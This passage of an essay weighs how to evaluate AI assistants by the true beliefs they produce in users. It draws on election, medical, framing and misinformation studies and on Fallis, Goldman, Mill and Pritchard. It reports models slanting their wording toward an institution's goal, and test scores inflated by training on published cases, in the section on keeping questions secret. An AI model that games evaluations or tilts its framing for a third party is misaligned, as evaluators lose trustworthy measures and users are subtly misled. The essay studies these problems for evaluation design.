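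McQue (2026) reported the companies' replies in a story for the broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers had asked some questions through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit responded that its own comparison had found similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

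NPR also ran its own test, in which reporters posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, so a test that stopped at the opening question would have recorded only refusals. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter.

OpenAI objected that an experiment meant to elicit a particular response does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic estimated that requests for voting advice appear in about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude. Both are fair points about sampling. But if a question set matched actual use, only about one question in 10,000 would ask for voting advice, so an assistant could handle every such request badly without noticeably lowering its score.

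Other tests in 2026 produced very different failure rates. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models on voting procedures in ten states, using questions developed in consultation with current and former election officials. It deliberately favoured states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), in the *Washington Post*, requested guides for addresses in every American county. One guide included a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by Forum AI that judged answers on bias and choice of sources as well as accuracy.

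| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovating for the Public Good | Voting logistics, from autocomplete | Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| Same | Same | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voting procedures in ten states, in English | Incomplete, outdated or wrong | 29% |
| Same | Same | Outdated or wrong | 12% |
| Schaul and Duncan | Voter guides for addresses in every county | Did not name the congressional district | 48% |
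| Forum AI, reported by Bloomberg Government | Elections | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Same | Same | Failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

The tests used different chatbots in different months, so the questions don't explain all of the variation. The definition of failure explains some of it, because switching definitions more than doubles the failure rate in each of the three tests that appear twice. Under the most similar definitions, the two tests of voting procedure had roughly equal failure rates, 13.9% and 12%.

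De la Fuente and colleagues also asked leading questions that contained false or misleading claims, such as claims about voting by noncitizens or the security of voting machines. All six models usually refuted these claims, and none endorsed them more than 4% of the time. But when asked about voting procedures, one of the six, Meta's Muse Spark, gave a complete and accurate answer only 61% of the time. An evaluator who asked only about conspiracy theories would have missed this and thought the chatbots nearly faultless.

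### What true answers leave out

Many of the failures de la Fuente and colleagues recorded were omissions. In 16% of the English answers about procedures, the main point was correct but something a voter needed was missing, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity. A voter who relied on such an answer could have had her ballot rejected even if everything in it was true.

Omissions are also common in AI medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 real cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice, along with variants of those cases. Physicians rated how beneficial or harmful each of 4,249 possible actions would be. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

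Smaller tests had similar results. *IatroBench* (2026) scored six models separately for harm from what they left out and harm from what they told the user. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for what it left out and 0.09 for what it told the user. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026), omission was the most common type of harm in answers about eye conditions. Groups of models that discussed a case gave harmful answers less often than single models did, but omissions made up 60% of the groups' harm, compared with 45% for single models. Discussion may remove bad advice more effectively than it adds missing information.

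Wu and colleagues found that information is also lost between the AI system and its user. They gave 101 physicians some cases with AI help and others with only conventional resources. The physicians did better with the AI, but they often left its valuable recommendations out of their own plans. So if users don't know about a serious risk, an evaluator has to check whether the assistant failed to mention it or the users failed to take it in.

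An assistant can also include all the important facts and still present them one-sidedly. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) invented 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. A model summarised the facts neutrally, then again on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as a financial firm that wanted people to invest.

The models rarely dropped facts for the institution's sake. Leaving out one of the three unfavourable facts would count as a shift of 0.33, and the largest average shift was 0.03. But favourable facts tended to come earlier, and the wording became more favourable, as it would if "$8,900" became "just $8,900". The wording changed most for DeepSeek v4 in its thinking mode, equivalent to about three in ten mentions of a fact going from neutral to favourable. Nobody tested readers, so the results don't show how much such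 changes would affect beliefs.

These models were given all six facts, whereas the models in the medical tests had to work out what was relevant. That may explain why omissions were so much more common in the medical tests. If so, a test that supplies the facts will underestimate how often an assistant leaves out something important.

In an experiment reported in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968 for more teaching about minorities. Some participants read Wikipedia summaries, and others read factually accurate summaries by GPT-4o. They then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

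The average was 3.47 after the Wikipedia summaries and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary ones. It was 3.67 when the researchers had told GPT-4o to adopt a liberal perspective and 3.36 when they had told it to adopt a conservative one. The difference between the Wikipedia and ordinary GPT-4o summaries is small, and it was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The effect also depends on the choice of events. In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, says that famous events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no effect, because people already have firm views about them.

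The experiment shows that two accurate accounts can leave readers with different attitudes, and they might leave them with different factual beliefs too. It doesn't show that GPT-4o misled anyone, because opinions about strikes have no V-value and Wikipedia's account could have been the slanted one. An evaluator who took her questions from one account would favour its readers. She should also ask about what readers might infer from the overall impression, such as whether the Seattle strikers won the pay rise they wanted. They didn't, but a reader of a stirring account of their solidarity might assume they did.

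Facts can also persuade. Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, reports experiments by Hause Lin and colleagues in which chatbots were less than half as persuasive when they could not use facts and evidence. Before a Massachusetts vote on legalising psychedelic drugs, a chatbot that argued for the measure raised support among sceptics by nearly 15 points, and one that argued against it lowered support among people in favour. Some of the chatbots' claims were false, but even if all of them had been true, a user could have gained V-value on every fact a chatbot mentioned and still ended up with a less accurate idea of the drugs' overall risks.

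### Choosing the questions better

Sampling real users' questions reduces the evaluator's influence, but the result depends on whose questions she samples. Political content appeared in 3.3% of WildChat conversations and 18.7% of those in ShareChat, which contains only conversations that people chose to make public. Zu warns that neither collection is a representative sample of AI users. In a separate poll, described in Anchor Change's *voters are using ai to fact check*, voters who had used or might use AI for political information most often wanted it to summarise news or political topics (44%) and check claims (43%).

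The evaluator should also sample whole conversations. In WildChat, politics came up in 2.6% of conversations with one user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more, and the New York test showed how much a follow-up can change an answer. But even whole conversations leave out the questions that nobody thought to ask. If the woman with heart disease asks only how fast triptans work, the sample won't include the question of whether they are dangerous for her.

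Weighting questions by the decisions they affect handles this case better, provided someone has added the safety question. Whether she takes a triptan should depend on whether triptans are safe for her, not on whether one comes as a nasal spray. If safety gets 80% of the weight and the nine benefits share the rest, the score is 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.80 × 0.40, or −0.24. The score is negative whenever safety has more than half the weight. Weighting questions by how much she wants to know the answers would make the score negative only if she was worried enough about her heart. Wu and colleagues took a similar approach to decision-based weighting when they gave severe errors more weight than mild ones.

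The evaluator then needs to know what decision each user faces, because the same fact can be crucial to one person and irrelevant to another. Questions that affect no decision also get no weight. Most people who read about the Seattle strike are just curious, and Goldman counted curiosity as a reason to value a true belief. Decision weights therefore suit medicine and voting better than history.

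The evaluator could also let other people choose the questions. Users can reject questions that don't matter to them, but experts can propose questions about dangers that users have never heard of. Wu and colleagues' physicians also largely agreed about which actions were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. A panel on immigration would probably agree less, since an economist, a headteacher and a campaigner could write lists of true and important facts that barely overlap. Including people from opposing sides would help get each side's main facts onto the list, but someone still has to choose the panel.

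The evaluator should keep some of the questions secret, however she chooses them. When Wu and colleagues trained two models on their published cases, the models scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the hidden ones. A developer who knew that the questions covered triptans and heart disease could fix that answer and leave similar omissions in answers about other drugs.

Reporting results by type of question avoids some of these choices. For the woman asking about triptans, the report would give +0.40 for benefits and −0.40 for safety instead of a single +0.32. De la Fuente and colleagues reported languages separately and found that 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. The Spanish figure is more useful to a Spanish-speaking voter than the average. An assistant that does better than another on every type of question will also have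 the higher overall score, however the evaluator weights the types.

If each assistant is better at some types of question, users have to decide which types matter to them, and a developer can advertise its most flattering result. Someone also has to define the types, and an average for "safety" could still hide one deadly omission among nine harmless side effects. Narrower types would expose the omission but contain fewer answers each. De la Fuente and colleagues asked seven standard questions in all ten states, once per model in each language. A model's English result on each question is therefore based on ten answers, and one mistake changes it by ten percentage points.

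## How should gains be added up across users and over time?

Even with a settled list of questions, an evaluator has to combine many people's results into one score. Goldman averages them, so one person's gain can make up for another's loss. An evaluator could instead give extra weight to people who know little or who most need to know. The evaluator also has to decide how to weigh present gains against later losses, because an assistant that answers a question today might leave its user less able to answer the next one alone.

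Fallis compares three outcomes in his paper on information ethics. The numbers stand for how much each of three people knows.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 5 | 6.7 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| C | 3 | 10 | 3 | 5.3 |

A is better than B because one person knows more and nobody knows less. A strict egalitarian might still prefer B, where everyone knows the same amount. Fallis thinks that preference would put an ethical concern for equality ahead of knowledge, since moving from A to B takes knowledge from one person without giving any to the others.

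B and C are harder to rank. Fallis has copyright in mind. On the standard account, weak copyright lets existing works spread widely, as in B, while strong copyright gives authors more reason to write new works that fewer people can afford, as in C. Lending libraries and fair-use exceptions might produce something like A. When no such solution is available, the evaluator needs a rule for weighing one person's knowledge against another's.

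Averaging favours C. A rule modelled on the political philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to the worst-off favours B, where the least informed people have 5 instead of 3. The priority need not be absolute to favour B. If we move from B to C, person 2 gains 5 and the other two lose 4 in total, so B is better if each unit they lose counts more than 1.25 times as much as each unit he gains.

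Goldman's example of a ship's crew suggests another rule, that each person should know what their post requires. If person 2 is the navigator and his extra knowledge concerns the coast ahead, C is better for the ship. If the numbers measure how much each person knows about launching the lifeboats, B is better.

### An assistant that helps skilled users most

Suppose an assistant gives terse, technical answers about medicines. Pharmacists' average degree of belief in the truth rises from 0.70 to 0.95, but patients' rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. A second assistant explains more but is less thorough, so pharmacists reach 0.80 and patients 0.65. If half the users are pharmacists, the first assistant has the higher average gain, at 0.15 against 0.125. Priority for the worst-off favours the second, because it leaves patients better informed. On the ship's-crew rule, which assistant is better depends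 on the question being asked, because pharmacists need to know how to store a drug in bulk and patients need to know whether to take it with food.

However, averaging doesn't always favour skilled users. In this example, the technical assistant has the higher average gain only if pharmacists make up more than 40% of users, and most people who ask about medicines are not pharmacists. V-value also can't rise above 1, so people who already know the answer have little to gain.

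Averaging gains across users puts small groups at a disadvantage. In the test of voting procedures, complete and accurate answers were 16 percentage points more common in English than in Spanish. If one user in ten asks in Spanish and the rest ask in English, closing that gap would raise the overall rate by 1.6 percentage points. Improving the English answers by two points would raise it by 1.8, so a developer who cared only about the average would work on the English answers.

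Fallis points out that averaging has a purely intellectual defence. If knowledge is the ultimate intellectual good, then more of it is better, whoever has it. Priority for the worst-off brings in a concern for justice, and the ship's-crew rule brings in practical needs, but he isn't sure that this makes either rule unacceptable. An evaluator can at least publish the result for the least informed users next to the average.

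### Many believers or many truths?

All these rules assume that two people who know the same fact have twice as much knowledge between them as one. Fallis questions this. He thinks Andrew Wiles added something much more valuable by finding the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem than one more mathematician would by learning an existing proof of another theorem. An evaluator might therefore count distinct truths instead of believers.

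This could even reverse the easy verdict on A and B. Suppose that in A, persons 1 and 3 know only things that person 2 also knows, while in B all three know different things. The group then knows 10 distinct truths in A and 15 in B. If distinct truths matter, A can be worse than B even though nobody knows less in A.

However, counting only distinct truths would be absurd for most of what assistants do. Goldman's example is a chemical hazard in a town. It takes less time and fewer resources for one person to discover it and tell everyone than for each resident to find it separately. Once the first person knows, the warning adds no new truth, but it could save many people. An ordinary assistant mostly passes on things that somebody already knows, so it would get almost no credit.

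The number of distinct truths that at least one person believes becomes important when millions of people get the same answer. Suppose 1,000 people each ask the same 100 yes-or-no questions and believe the answers they get. If they all use one assistant that gives everyone the same answers and is right on 80 questions, nobody learns the other 20 truths. Now suppose they are split evenly among ten sources that are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently. Each person still gets about 80 answers right, so the average V-value is the same. But the chance that all ten sources are wrong on a given question is about one in ten million, so almost every truth is believed by someone.

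The ten sources also produce much more disagreement, which is useful if people compare answers. A majority of the ten would be right about 97% of the time. Users of the single assistant would find that they all agreed, and might wrongly take this as confirmation.

*Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, describes a change of this kind, which it calls "epistemic centralization". Search engines displayed competing sources and left users to compare them, whereas an AI system combines its sources into a single authoritative reply. The contrast is real but easy to exaggerate. Many of the free websites that a search engine listed had copied from Wikipedia, so they could all repeat the same mistake, and AI assistants don't always give everyone the same answer.

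### Knowing now or knowing later

Adding up gains over time raises much the same problem as adding them up across people. In another of Fallis's examples, the numbers represent how much one person knows at three successive times.

| Outcome | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Goldman held that it is better to acquire true beliefs sooner. By that principle X is better than 0, 0, 3, but the principle doesn't settle whether X is better than Y, where the person ends up knowing more. Adding up the three periods favours X. But if the person keeps what she knows for a fourth period, Y overtakes X by 10 to 9, so the ranking can depend on how many periods the evaluator counts.

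Economists often discount future goods. Doing so here would favor X, but it is unclear whether knowledge is less valuable merely because it comes later. Whether people know something when they need it often matters more. If the person has to decide about an operation at time 3, Y is better.

Fallis considers the suggestion that this conflict seldom arises, because early knowledge usually leads to more knowledge later. An AI assistant may be an exception if people get the right answers from it but learn little they can use without it.

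Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied this over a month. Of the 105 adults they recruited in the United States and Britain, 67 completed three sessions two weeks apart and passed the attention checks. In each session, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to persuade them of the right answer, and judged the items again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

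While people were using the chatbot, their accuracy rose by 22.4 percentage points in the first session, 15.3 in the second and 26.1 in the third, or about 21 on average. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. The researchers had removed six of their original 55 items because the chatbot got them wrong, so an assistant that sometimes misled people would have helped less.

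The participants showed no sign of learning to do the task themselves. Between week 0 and week 4, their accuracy at the start of a session, before they used the chatbot, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. Their accuracy on new items just after using it fell by 15.3 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of the second decline came from failing to recognise fakes.

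The evidence that the chatbot did lasting harm is weaker. No comparison group did the same tasks without AI, so boredom or tiredness may explain some of the decline. The smaller drop at the start of sessions suggests that people partly recovered between them. But Rani and colleagues cite another study in which doctors who had used AI to detect cancer became worse at detecting it alone, so the worry extends beyond news pictures.

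Suppose the chatbot did cause the decline, and a regular user gains 0.21 in V-value on each news item she discusses with it and loses 0.15 on each item she judges alone. She gains overall only if she discusses more than about 42% of the news she sees. If the loss is only 0.07, as the results from the start of the sessions suggest, she needs to discuss more than about a quarter. A belief test that covered only the conversations would miss the loss on items she judges alone.

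Users can't easily report the loss themselves. Eighteen participants began sceptical of the chatbot and gained confidence in it over the month, although the group's unaided accuracy did not improve. One participant said in week 0 that they had learned nothing from it, but by week 4 said it had taught them how to check a story against other sources.

Some ways of helping may have better long-term effects. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards, but no better during the conversation. That resembles Y, with less knowledge now and more later. But the study covered many conversational strategies and few people, so some correlations would probably have appeared by chance. Randomly assigning people to a questioning or an answering chatbot would be a better test.

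### Should an assistant withhold a truth that people misread?

Fallis uses X and Y to explain part of the disagreement between Goldman and Mill about restricting misleading messages. On Goldman's view, keeping some statements from people can prevent them from being misled today, as in X, while on Mill's view, people will know more in the end if nobody restricts what they hear, as in Y. This part of the disagreement is separate from the question of how heavily to weigh error against ignorance.

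Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that people improve their opinions by correcting mistakes, which takes discussion as well as experience. We are entitled to rely on an opinion only when others have been free to refute it and have failed. A censor who suppresses a true statement by mistake also makes the mistake harder to discover, and future generations lose the truth too.

Goldman doubted that unrestricted speech would expose people to many points of view, because one side of an issue can disappear in the mass of information on the Internet. He also gave an example of restriction in practice: American courts keep some kinds of evidence from jurors because it would probably mislead them. Pritchard (2013), in *Epistemic paternalism and epistemic value*, adds that the defendant is the main beneficiary of this practice, whereas paternalism normally aims to benefit the person whose freedom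 it limits.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* points out that an argument based on true belief is an objection only to incompetent censorship, because it gives no reason to object to a censor who reliably suppressed only false statements. But an assistant may also have reason to leave out something true.

Suppose 9,500 of a town's 10,000 residents have had a vaccine. Twenty people go to hospital with the disease, ten vaccinated and ten not. Unvaccinated residents are therefore 19 times as likely to end up in hospital, but a reader might conclude that the vaccine does nothing because half the patients were vaccinated. The table gives invented figures for how much a user's belief in the truth changes after she asks an assistant whether the vaccine works.

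| Reply | Half the patients were vaccinated | The vaccine works | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it works and leaves the figure out | 0 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Gives the figure alone | +0.50 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Gives the figure and explains it | +0.50 | +0.10 | +0.30 |

If the questions have equal weight, explaining the figure scores highest. But the explanation takes effort to follow, so she ends up a little less sure that the vaccine works than if she had never seen the figure. If the question of whether the vaccine works has more than five-sixths of the weight, leaving the figure out scores highest. This is a reasonable weight for someone deciding whether to be vaccinated, so a veritist can't rule out withholding a truth in principle.

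The result may change a week later if a friend sends her the figure without any explanation. Suppose her belief that the vaccine works then falls by 0.40, leaving her 0.20 below where she started. Someone who had already read the explanation might not have changed her mind. She may also start to wonder what else the assistant left out. The study of election rumours gives some support for preparing people in advance, although the rumours it tested were false.

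Withholding a fact can also affect beliefs on other subjects. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, argues that pieces of evidence interact in complex ways, so interfering with a person's reasoning on one question can distort it on another. A vaccinated man who never learns that ten vaccinated people went to hospital might ignore his own symptoms. Joshi concludes that such interference is justified only if the person interfering knows an exceptional amount, which is rare. A developer who can't foresee what millions of users will do with a fact is unlikely to know that much.

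Goldman distinguished restrictions on senders from restrictions on people seeking information that is already available. He saw possible benefits in the first but did not endorse the second. On this distinction, leaving out the hospital figure is easier to defend than refusing to give it to someone who asks. Fallis can't see why the distinction matters intellectually, since both can have a similar effect on what people know. For an assistant, leaving the figure out may even be worse than refusing, because a user who is refused at least knows there is something to look up.

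An assistant should therefore normally give the figure and explain it. The case for leaving it out depends on a test taken soon after the reply and on being confident that the omission will do no harm elsewhere.

### Does it matter whether users think for themselves?

A veritist can value users' independence because it leads to true beliefs later. Mill gives reasons of this kind. He thought that truth gains more from the mistakes of people who study a question and think for themselves than from the true opinions of people who don't let themselves think. He also observed that beliefs without grounds tend to give way to the slightest argument. People who can judge for themselves are also better off when their assistant is wrong or unavailable.

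An evaluator can capture all of this in V-value if she measures enough. She can test people on new questions after taking the assistant away, as Rani and colleagues did, and see how they do when the assistant gives a wrong answer. She can also follow them for years and include the people they inform. She can then compare the truths people miss now while becoming independent with the truths they learn later as a result.

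In *On Liberty*, Mill also imagined someone holding a true opinion as a prejudice that no argument could shake. He wrote that "this is not knowing the truth", and that a rational being ought not to hold a truth in this way. *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* calls this his deliberative argument and describes it as stronger than the argument from true belief, because it also applies to a perfectly reliable censor. According to the encyclopedia, Mill did not value liberty for its own sake. He thought that a good life uses capacities such as deliberation, and that people can't use them well without free discussion.

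Pritchard goes further and treats individual freedom and autonomy as good in themselves. He also thinks that understanding is a special kind of achievement and part of a flourishing life. A child may know from a parent that faulty wiring burned his house down, but he doesn't understand the fire until he grasps how faulty wiring can cause one. Promoting understanding can conflict with protecting true beliefs. If noticing some feature of her situation would make a woman doubt several truths, hiding it from her would protect her true beliefs, but noticing it might be her first step towards understanding.

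No rule for adding up gains in V-value can give credit for independence that never changes what anybody believes, just as V-value couldn't rank Yolanda, who knew the Yankees' statistics, above Steve, who liked their uniforms. Suppose a new rent law will reduce the supply of housing. Nadia works through the evidence with an assistant's help until she is 95% sure of this, while Omar asks the assistant and is 95% sure straight away. If the difference in method affects no other belief, V-value puts Omar slightly ahead because he learned the truth sooner.

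A veritist can accept that Nadia is better off in some way but deny that the difference is intellectual. Pritchard's distinction allows this, since true belief could be the only basic intellectual good while understanding also had ethical value. Veritism could then be correct about intellectual value, but a developer who looked only at V-value would overlook a reason to help users work things out.

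How much of that help to give is a separate question. Pritchard notes that good parents, when circumstances allow, often guide a child to a reliable source and let her find the answer. He adds that limiting people's freedom now can increase it later, because people who understand their options are better able to run their own lives. But an adult who asks which platform her train leaves from has usually decided not to work it out herself. An assistant that made her practise reading the timetable might improve her skills, but it would also override her choice of what to think about.
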